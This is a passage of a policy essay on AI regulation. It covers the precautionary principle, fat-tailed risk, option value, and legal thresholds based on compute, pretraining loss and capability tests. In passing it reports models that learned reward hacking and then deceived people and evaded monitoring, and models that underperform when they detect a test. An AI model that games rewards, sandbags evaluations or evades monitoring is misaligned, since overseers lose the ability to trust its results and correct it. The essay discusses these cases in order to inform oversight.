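Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle as a truism that is still useful against companies demanding absolute proof of harm. He objects to the strong version because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, rather than because it leads to too much regulation. Every option creates some risk. Keeping a new medicine off the market until it has passed long trials protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it. A ban on nuclear power can increase the use of coal. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water would close some small water companies and drive their customers to private wells containing even more arsenic.

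Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why the precautionary principle is popular, even if he is right that it gives no guidance. People feel losses more keenly than gains they never receive, and they worry more about dangers that come easily to mind. They therefore notice the risk from a new drug and overlook the patients it would have saved. The principle seems to give an answer only because they have ignored part of the problem.

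In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to defend the principle against a dilemma posed by critics, who say that its weak version is trivial and its strong version incoherent. He rejects several simple solutions. Requiring a minimum of scientific evidence before the principle applies doesn't help, he argues, if the harm from the precaution also meets that standard. He also finds Gardiner's approach inadequate because many decision rules give the same answer in Gardiner's special case, so it provides little guidance on which rule to follow in harder cases.

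Steel's answer is proportionality, as described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. A regulator first writes a version of the precautionary principle that specifies the kind of harm, the evidence needed to link the activity to it, and the precaution to take. A consistency test then rules out any version that would also forbid its own precaution. If two precautions pass, an efficiency test favours the cheaper one. Steel applies this to climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, which he doesn't consider a catastrophe. A principle aimed at catastrophes can therefore recommend the tax without also forbidding it.

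This answers the charge that the principle must always contradict itself. But whether the principle gives useful guidance depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and the reviewer complains that Steel never defines the term. In the invented table, stopping is the only acceptable precaution if a loss of 60 units is a catastrophe. Otherwise, stages are also acceptable, and the efficiency test favours them because they give up less.

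The precautionary principle could be used to argue both for and against a ban on advanced AI. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version under which society should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Someone who thinks advanced AI might prevent a deadly pandemic could argue that stopping its development is also such an activity. To pass Steel's consistency test, supporters of a ban would have to show that this argument is less plausible than their own, or choose a milder precaution. The principle can constrain that argument, but applying it still requires comparing the risks on both sides.

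### Harms with no clear upper limit

The table assumes that the worst possible loss is 1,000 units. Cost-benefit analysis can break down altogether when nobody can set such a limit. Suppose, in another invented example, that harms come in sizes of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on without end. The smallest has a probability of 1 per cent, and each size is a tenth as likely as the one before. The expected harm is:

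(0.01 × 10) + (0.001 × 100) + (0.0001 × 1,000) + … = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + …

This sum grows without limit. If each size were a hundredth as likely as the one before, the terms would shrink to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total would be about 0.11. Economists call the distribution behind the growing sum fat-tailed, because the probability of extreme harm falls too slowly to offset the harm's growing size.

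Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that not knowing the true distribution of outcomes should raise the probability we assign to extreme ones. Suppose an analyst expects temperatures to follow a bell curve. A result five standard deviations above the average then has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the true standard deviation is twice as large, the chance rises to about one in 16,000. As with the collider, most of the danger comes from the possibility that the analyst's model is wrong. More data would help, but extreme events are rare, so the data contain little information about them.

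The result that Weitzman called the dismal theorem combines this uncertainty with risk aversion. Let y be the logarithm of future consumption divided by present consumption, so that a large negative y means a collapse in living standards. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people, and a common formula makes its value proportional to e^(−ηy), where η is the degree of risk aversion. If f(y) is the probability density of each outcome, the expected value is proportional to:

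∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

As y becomes more negative, the first factor grows exponentially. If f is a bell curve with a known spread, f shrinks faster than the first factor grows, and the integral is finite. But if analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data, f shrinks only like a power of y, and the integral is infinite. Taken literally, an infinite integral means that society should give up almost everything today to secure slightly more in a ruined future.

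Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, grants that Weitzman made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions. But he finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. He explains elsewhere that it requires both fat tails and strong risk aversion. The infinite result also disappears if the worst loss, however terrible, has a finite value. Weitzman later called that result empirically unbelievable.

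With a finite worst case, an analyst can calculate the expected harm, but the result is unreliable. It depends mostly on a guess about the worst thing that could happen, which is the part of the problem people understand least. In the series above, the expected harm is 0.8 if the analyst stops at the eighth size and 2 if the analyst stops at the twentieth.

The theorem is also a poor argument for banning a technology. If proceeding at full speed and proceeding in stages both left some fat-tailed chance of disaster, both would have an infinite expected loss, and a regulator could not use expected value to rank them, even though one is plainly safer. If stopping also left such a chance, perhaps through a pandemic that the technology would have prevented, all three choices would have an infinite expected loss, which is a mathematical version of Sunstein's paralysis. The theorem still gives a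 regulator reason to distrust a cost-benefit analysis that covers only the well-understood outcomes, and to value policies that cut off the most extreme ones.

### Keeping options open

The calculations so far treat the regulator's choice as final. In practice, a regulator can often decide again later with better information, as long as the first decision hasn't ruled out the alternatives. Analysts who use robust decision making often design strategies that change as new information arrives. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the value of this flexibility. A government that preserves a wilderness can still develop it next year, but it can't undo a development that turns out to be a mistake.

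Economists call the extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn.

A third invented example shows how it works. A project will gain 100 units in a benign world and lose 1,000 in a catastrophic one, which has a probability of 5 per cent. Starting now is worth 45:

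(0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) = 45

Waiting a year costs 10. If the regulator learns nothing during the year and then lets the project start anyway, waiting is worth 35, and it would have been better to start now. But if the year reveals which world it is, the regulator can allow the project only in the benign one:

(0.95 × 100) − 10 = 85

The information is worth 50 units, the difference between 85 and 35. Waiting is therefore better, even though starting immediately has a positive expected value. If the chance that the year will bring an answer is only r, waiting is worth 35 + 50r, which is more than 45 if r is above 20 per cent. So the case for a delay depends partly on how likely anyone is to learn enough during it.

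Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not development went ahead. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and stresses that their argument for postponing development applies in that setting. When people can learn only by trying something out, waiting costs 10 and brings no information.

Suppose that a small trial takes the same year and settles the question. In the benign world the project gains 90 instead of 100, because of the delay. In the catastrophic world the trial loses 60, and the regulator then stops the project. The trial is worth more than starting at full scale or waiting without learning:

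(0.95 × 90) − (0.05 × 60) = 82.5

However, if the trial itself could cause the full loss of 1,000, it would be worth only 35.5, and starting small would offer no protection. Option value is therefore a reason to delay when research can answer the question without the activity, and a reason to proceed in stages when only experience can answer it and the early stages are safe enough.

Each side of an argument about regulation tends to make the assumption about learning from harm that suits its case. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) argues that risk-management regulation can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Howell expects some harm to be inevitable as society learns about new AI applications, and prefers rules for particular uses to general ones. This position is reasonable where early use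 causes limited harm that people can correct. It is much less persuasive where the first harm could be a catastrophe, which is the danger that supporters of a pause in AI development usually have in mind.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who dies while waiting for a treatment cannot benefit from its later approval. The OECD notes that money spent on specialised equipment to comply with a policy may be impossible to recover, so regulating can have irreversible effects too. Until 2023, the US government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis told agencies that they might consider deferring a decision until they had more data, but warned that delay has costs too. Sunstein points out that an agency without the information to assess a risk will often be unable to work out whether waiting is worthwhile.

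Both kinds of learning are possible with AI. Researchers can develop better tests and study existing models without anyone training a more capable one, but they can't fully discover how customers will use or misuse a model until customers have it. Releasing a model is a small step if only a few customers get it and the company can withdraw it. Publishing the model's weights is therefore not a small step, even if only a few people download them at first, because the company can't recall them.

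## What should a legal threshold measure?

A law that treats powerful AI models more strictly than weak ones needs a way to tell them apart. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, so regulators have to use a proxy, which is something easy to measure that stands in for the danger. Drink-driving laws, for example, limit the alcohol in a driver's blood because police can't measure how likely the driver is to crash, but can estimate blood alcohol at the roadside with a breath test.

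A good proxy for an AI model's danger would have four qualities. Regulators would know its value early, ideally before training, when they can still choose any response. Companies would find it hard to change the value without also changing the danger. Models above the threshold would usually be more dangerous than models below it. The value would also be easy to check. No known quantity has all four qualities. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, OpenAI has proposed pretraining loss, and Anthropic wants to add measures of what finished models can do.

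### Training compute in three laws

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million a year, for the strictest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million a year |

European Union law has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this category, but a company may argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission may add a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves.

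California's definition depends only on compute, counting the operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification. The revenue test then determines which developers count as large and have the most duties. New York's legislature first passed a bill that used how much a developer had spent on computing, but later amendments matched the law to California's figures. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

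Compute does very well on two of the four tests, because a company can calculate it before training starts and an inspector can check it cheaply. A common approximation for pretraining is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of adjustable numbers the network uses for each fragment of text, and D is the number of fragments it processes. A model that uses 500 billion numbers per fragment and trains on 33 trillion fragments needs about 10²⁶ operations. The inspector can check that figure against the hardware. If a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them usefully busy 40 per cent of the time, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days. A company would find it hard to hide that many chips and the electricity they use.

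The threshold also spares small developers legal work. A university group that used ten of those chips for the same 29 days would fall below California's threshold by a factor of ten thousand, and could work that out without a lawyer.

Revenue is even easier to check, but it measures how well a company can afford regulation, not how dangerous its models are. A laboratory funded by investors could train an extremely capable model while earning almost nothing.

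### Why the same compute now buys more ability

A compute threshold rests on the assumption that all operations are equally valuable, which was never quite true and is becoming less so because better training methods get the same ability from fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations when California passed its law in 2025 would need about 3 × 10²⁵ a year later and about 10²⁵ the year after. Models as capable as those the legislature had in mind would by then be far below the law's threshold.

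A regulator who tracked only compute would have missed the recent acceleration in AI research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who says that gains in efficiency, rather than in total compute, appear to be a very large part of that acceleration. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's doubled pace of progress.

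Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between training compute and dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. California's law counts the computing operations used for reinforcement learning. But an operation used for practising hacking tasks may add far more dangerous ability than one used for reading web pages, and the total doesn't show how a company divided its compute between the two.

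Companies can also spend compute after training. A model that works on a problem for an hour instead of a minute, or tries it a hundred times and keeps the best answer, can succeed where it would otherwise fail. None of this compute counts towards the three laws' thresholds. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a three-way trade-off between spending compute on pretraining, on later training and on use, and reports that the trade-off had not favoured pretraining for about a year. A law that counts only training compute therefore leaves out one of the main ways companies make their systems more capable.

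Anthropic's models suggest how much this matters for the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. In March 2025, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It expected future models to be much bigger. Yet Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, reportedly said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run.

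If so, the threshold divides frontier models instead of capturing them all. Most Claude models could still meet California's definition, because the law adds runs together. A model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold in total, though neither run would alone. With only 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, it would stay below the threshold. The most dangerous models may also be among the minority that did have a single run above 10²⁶. But if a leading developer can make most of its models without such a run, whether a model falls above or below 10²⁶ is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would probably capture most of these models, along with many weaker ones.

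Legislators could lower the figure regularly, and California's law already requires a state agency to review its definitions every year. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats which companies to cover as a design choice California still has to make. It describes the law's main aim as producing more evidence about AI risks. A rough proxy is tolerable for that purpose, since a company wrongly included mostly faces extra paperwork. The same proxy would be much harder to defend as the sole ground for stopping a training run.

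### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pretraining loss avoids one of the main weaknesses of compute as a measure because it falls whether a company improves its models with more chips or better methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies should use this loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

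To measure the loss, a developer gives the model a text that it has not seen and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. With n fragments, the loss is:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, L. OpenAI measures both on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68.

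| Stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| First solutions to open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Next expected window | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 |

In the earlier dice comparison, OpenAI's models went from guessing the roll of a 2.7-sided die to guessing the roll of a 2.1-sided one. All of that progress falls within a narrow range of numbers, so any limit would need precise measurement. An error of 0.05 would be more than half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

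Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. He does not give a number for the first limit. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for companies to agree on limits, but did not name a number or an outside body to check compliance.

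Loss is useful as a trigger because it is available fairly early. A company can use scaling laws to forecast it before a large run, then measure it during the run and stop if it gets too close to the limit. A loss limit also doesn't require a list of dangers. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next window and that "we may not be testing for them today". Unlike a test for known dangers, a loss limit could still stop a company from reaching those abilities.

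But this also makes it hard to choose the limit. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI knows that 0.76 was important because it looked back at what its models could do. It has no comparable evidence for 0.70, so a limit there would be an informed guess about where new abilities might appear.

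### Similar loss, very different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it doesn't measure anything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

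Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, a single number that summarises results on many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If a law had set the limit at a loss of 0.90, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The extra ability of o1 and o3 came mainly from later training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

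OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. A legal threshold based on loss would have given no warning during that period. It might have worked better since then, because the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

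Some of the graph's shape may come from the measurement itself. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects so, although Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that it uses a small body of code for the measurement. It also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not account for that.

### How a company could change its score

Differences in how models divide text cause a larger problem when regulators compare companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more fragments per word than OpenAI's. Loss is an average over fragments, so splitting the same text into more of them lowers the loss.

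Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of −ln p over the whole passage is 900 for each. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 fragments and the other into 1,300, their losses per fragment are 0.90 and 0.69, and the lower loss would put the second model in Pachocki's window of new abilities. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of fragments would remove this difference.

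A single legal threshold for loss would mean something different at each company, because each company measures loss on its own private code and some code is more predictable than other code. Kaplan says outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' curves but not their levels. OpenAI's 0.76 therefore has no known equivalent at Anthropic.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover consider this problem fairly easy to solve. A third party could assemble a text, keep it secret so that companies couldn't train on it, and use it to test every company's models. Even then, a model trained on more text of the same kind would get a lower loss without necessarily being more dangerous.

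Larsen and colleagues worry more about deliberate manipulation. Under a loss limit, a company benefits from making its model look worse at predicting text. They give the extreme example of a capable model that can never write the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every fragment that contains a Z, so its loss is infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite.

An auditor would notice that immediately, but a smaller change would be enough. Suppose the company spoils the model's predictions for just one fragment in a hundred, making the correct answer about 22,000 times less probable. This adds 10 to −ln p for each of those fragments, so it adds 0.1 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then have a measured loss of 0.79, well above the level at which OpenAI's models started solving open problems. To catch this, auditors would have to read the training program and the data, and perhaps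 train the model a little further to see whether the missing ability came back.

Companies could also change the number without meaning to cheat, for example by training a model to predict several fragments at once or by dividing text in a new way. Kaplan warns that details of the training setup and the evaluation's format can also change the result. Compute is harder to manipulate this way because operations need physical chips.

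### What companies would do instead of pretraining

A limit on one kind of progress gives companies a reason to spend more on the others. Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he says may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting a high score through a loophole. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

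Open-weight models, whose loss outsiders can measure, provide some evidence of how much a loss limit would slow progress if companies switched to improving models without lowering their loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models built on pretrained models with the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

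Ivanov is unsure that it holds for them. The estimate comes from a period when companies could improve pretraining too, and a company that could no longer do so would probably put more money and staff into later training. Progress under a limit might then be faster than 52 per cent, or it might run into diminishing returns.

Larsen and colleagues suspect that later training could already turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build even more capable systems despite the limit. They also expect companies to keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit prevents them from using. If a company later broke the agreement or someone stole these methods, AI capabilities could jump suddenly. They still support the proposal because a temporary slowdown would provide more time and companies could amend an imperfect standard later.

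That is a reasonable case for including a loss limit in an agreement to slow development, but a weaker one for making loss the only legal trigger. Regulators would have the most trouble with a company that improved its models through reinforcement learning alone, because its reported loss would stay the same while its models became more dangerous.

### Measuring ability directly

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring the danger a law is meant to prevent. If the danger is that a model will help criminals break into computer networks, it makes sense to set the threshold at a level of skill in breaking into networks, however the model acquired it.

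Testers can measure a dangerous ability only after the model exists. They can test partly trained versions, but the ability may appear in the last weeks of reinforcement learning. A failed test also sets only a lower bound on ability, and a legal threshold would give companies less reason to raise that bound. Companies now compete for high scores, but they might then prefer tests with poor tools and little time, because a low score would save them money.

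A threshold also needs a test that stays informative, but most benchmarks eventually become too easy. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2 per cent in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93 per cent are impossible without cheating. A law with a threshold of 90 per cent on this exam would soon have covered every serious model without separating the strongest from the rest.

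Capability indices, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, get round this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who have taken different exams. In a common version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores researchers have collected. On an invented benchmark with b = 140 and a = 0.1, a model with an ability of 127, like GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, would be expected to score about 21 per cent. One at 142.5, like o1, would score about 56 per cent, and one at 149, like o3, about 71 per cent. When models reach the top of this benchmark, researchers can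 add a harder one without starting a new scale.

But the numbers on the scale have no natural meaning. Adding 50 to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. A law that set a limit of 150 would therefore have to specify the benchmarks and models that fix the scale. The distances between models also depend on the assumptions behind the formula. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

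Companies' own indices are also hard for outsiders to check. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation and its index, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores cannot be compared with Epoch AI's. A regulator who adopted Anthropic's index would rely on a scale that a regulated company built and could change.

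An index can also obscure a dangerous ability by averaging it with others, as Epoch AI's general index apparently did with Claude Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits. Triggers for cyberattacks and biological weapons would each need their own test. But separate tests would again miss abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which a general index or a loss limit has some chance of catching.

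### Combining measures

Kaplan proposes that companies track a combination of measures: models' general ability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and offers to share data with OpenAI and others. His main concern is recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing more capable successors) without human oversight.

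These measures would cover much of what loss leaves out. An index measured on finished models would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. A model's ability to evade monitoring directly affects whether people would notice it misbehaving. But these measures take the most work to check, and a regulator could not repeat METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic for every new model.

How a law combines the measures matters as much as which ones it includes. Suppose a rule applies when a model's loss falls below 0.90 or its index score exceeds 140. The rule would cover GPT-4.5 because of its loss and o3 because of its score. If the law required a model to meet both conditions, it would cover neither, and a company could avoid it by manipulating whichever number was easier to change. An "either" rule is harder to evade, but it covers more models that turn out to be harmless.

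The European approach already combines measures to some extent, using compute as an early filter and an assessment of ability for disputed cases. A regulator could add loss to these measures. It could use planned compute to decide which companies must report a training run, forecasts of loss to decide when to look more closely, and tests of the finished model to decide what restrictions it needs. The regulator would then pay for expensive tests only when the compute or forecast loss justified them.

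California may move towards direct oversight of how companies develop AI. On 18 November the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, so regulators would not have to wait for a finished model. Companies would disclose how far they had automated their AI research, and the state would gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement.

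Such a cap would target one of the most feared routes to catastrophe, regardless of a model's compute or loss, but it would need a definition that companies can't easily evade. The state describes recursive self-improvement as a situation in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". Read literally, that definition would not cover a company whose staff approved each new design with little understanding of it. A measure of how much AI speeds up research would be harder to evade, but companies and regulators would have to estimate it because nobody can observe how fast the research would go without AI.

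## Where should the line be drawn, and who must prove which side a system is on?

Once a regulator has chosen what to measure, the law still needs two numbers, which people often confuse. A risk threshold is the level of probable harm above which society won't accept an activity, such as a yearly chance of one in a million that an accident kills 1,000 people. Setting it is a value judgement, and voters have as much right to make it as engineers do. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company has to add safeguards or stop. Setting it well is mostly a technical problem that depends on how accurate the tests are and how fast the models are improving.

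### How much harm do other industries accept?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected numerical limits from several industries. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one about every 20 years. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

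These numbers differ between industries and countries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

Copying another industry's risk limit for AI would be risky, because rules that look similar for small accidents diverge for large ones. The Dutch nuclear industry allows a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people. The US dam guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year is less strict, and the difference grows with the number of deaths.

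| Deaths in one accident | Dutch nuclear limit, per year | US dam guideline, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in a billion |

The last row applies both rules to accidents far larger than those they were written for, but a million deaths is the scale that people worry about with engineered viruses. At that scale the two rules differ by a factor of a million. A company could not show that it met the Dutch figure because, as with the collider, the chance of a mistake in its argument would be far larger than one in 10¹⁵.

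Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI might forbid a model from raising the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X dollars of damage by more than Y percentage points, but they leave X and Y blank. A regulator who filled them in would also have to decide whether to limit each kind of harm separately or all of them together. The US regulator of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If a law allowed each of 50 kinds of AI harm a yearly chance of one in 10,000, it could allow a total chance of about one in 200.

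Companies have not clearly defined acceptable risk either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework a score of 7 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, because readers have to infer the tolerance from its capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists tying acceptable risk to actual harms as an unsolved problem.

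Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. A company that sets a threshold in advance finds it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. A threshold in deaths or dollars also lets a regulator compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and spend money where it will prevent the most harm. But somebody has to estimate the risk before comparing it with the threshold, and even for ransomware the estimates spanned a 200-fold range. A strict threshold would also reward companies for producing low estimates, which is easy when so much depends on judgement.

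### From accepted harm to a level of ability

Their main proposal is to use risk thresholds indirectly. A regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then model how a given ability could lead to harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Companies would test each model for that level of ability, so nobody would need to make a new estimate of deaths for each one.

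Suppose society will accept at most one successful attack of a given kind per century, or 0.01 a year. If five groups attempt it each year, each attempt can have at most a 0.2 per cent chance of success. If 50 groups attempt it, the limit falls to 0.02 per cent. The capability threshold therefore depends on the number of would-be attackers, which evaluators cannot learn by testing the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do while governments have the intelligence on attackers, so neither can do the calculation alone.

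In practice, companies mostly ask whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely that is. A threshold set this way can be too strict if few people could exploit the ability, or too lax if many could. Thresholds are also often vaguely worded. Jackson and colleagues note that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning significant help to someone making a biological weapon, don't include a number that a regulator could enforce consistently.

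### Why act before the danger level?

Suppose analysts agree that a model becomes dangerous when its ability reaches D on some scale. A company that waits for a test score of D may act too late, because the model may have improved since the last test or the test may have underestimated its ability. The company therefore needs to act at a score below D, with a safety margin large enough to cover both possibilities.

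If ability grows by g points a month and the company tests every m months, a model that passes today will have gained gm points by the next test. The company therefore needs to catch any model whose true ability is above D − gm.

Now let the test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. A score falls short of the true ability by more than 1.645σ only 5 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a model that is exactly at D − gm, the company has to act at a score of:

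action level = D − (gm + 1.645σ)

If ability grows by 2 points a month, tests take place every 3 months and σ is 4 points, the margin is:

(2 × 3) + (1.645 × 4) = 6 + 6.58 ≈ 12.6 points

If danger begins at 150, the company should act at 137.4. The table gives the chance that it would do so for models of different true ability.

| True ability | Chance that the company acts |
|---|---|
| 130 | 3% |
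| 135 | 27% |
| 140 | 74% |
| 144 | 95% |
| 150 | 99.9% |

The margin leads to restrictions on many harmless models. A model that scores 140 would still be 4 points below the danger level by the next test, but the company would probably restrict it anyway. At 2 points a month, the margin equals about six months of progress, so a typical model would face restrictions about that long before it became dangerous.

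Better testing allows a smaller margin without adding risk. Monthly testing would shrink it to 8.6 points. Averaging four tests with independent errors would halve σ and shrink the margin to 9.3 points, and doing both would shrink it to 5.3. But averaging reduces only random errors. If every test underestimates a model by five points, because the testers have poor tools or the model performs below its ability when it detects a test, the company has to add five points to the margin, though it will seldom know the size of the error.

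The formula also assumes steady growth. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits. At 2 points a month, that lead would be 14 points, which is more than the whole margin. A model at 130 would almost certainly pass its test. The company would expect an ability of 136 three months later, but a jump of 14 points above the trend would take it to 150.

The right margin depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. The 1.645 in the formula comes from accepting a 5 per cent chance of missing a model at D − gm, and nothing in statistics requires that choice. Accepting a 20 per cent chance would reduce the margin to 9.4 points, while accepting a 0.1 per cent chance would increase it to 18.4.

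Let M be the cost of leaving a dangerous model unrestricted, F the cost of restricting a harmless one, and p the probability that a model with a given score is dangerous. Restricting the model is cheaper on average when:

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act once p exceeds 1 per cent. If it does only four times as much, the company can wait until p exceeds 20 per cent. The ratio depends on the response as well as the danger. Extra filters inconvenience some customers, whereas halting a training run can waste months of work. So it makes sense to set a lower threshold for mild precautions and a higher one for more disruptive ones.

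### How Anthropic decided when its tests were unclear

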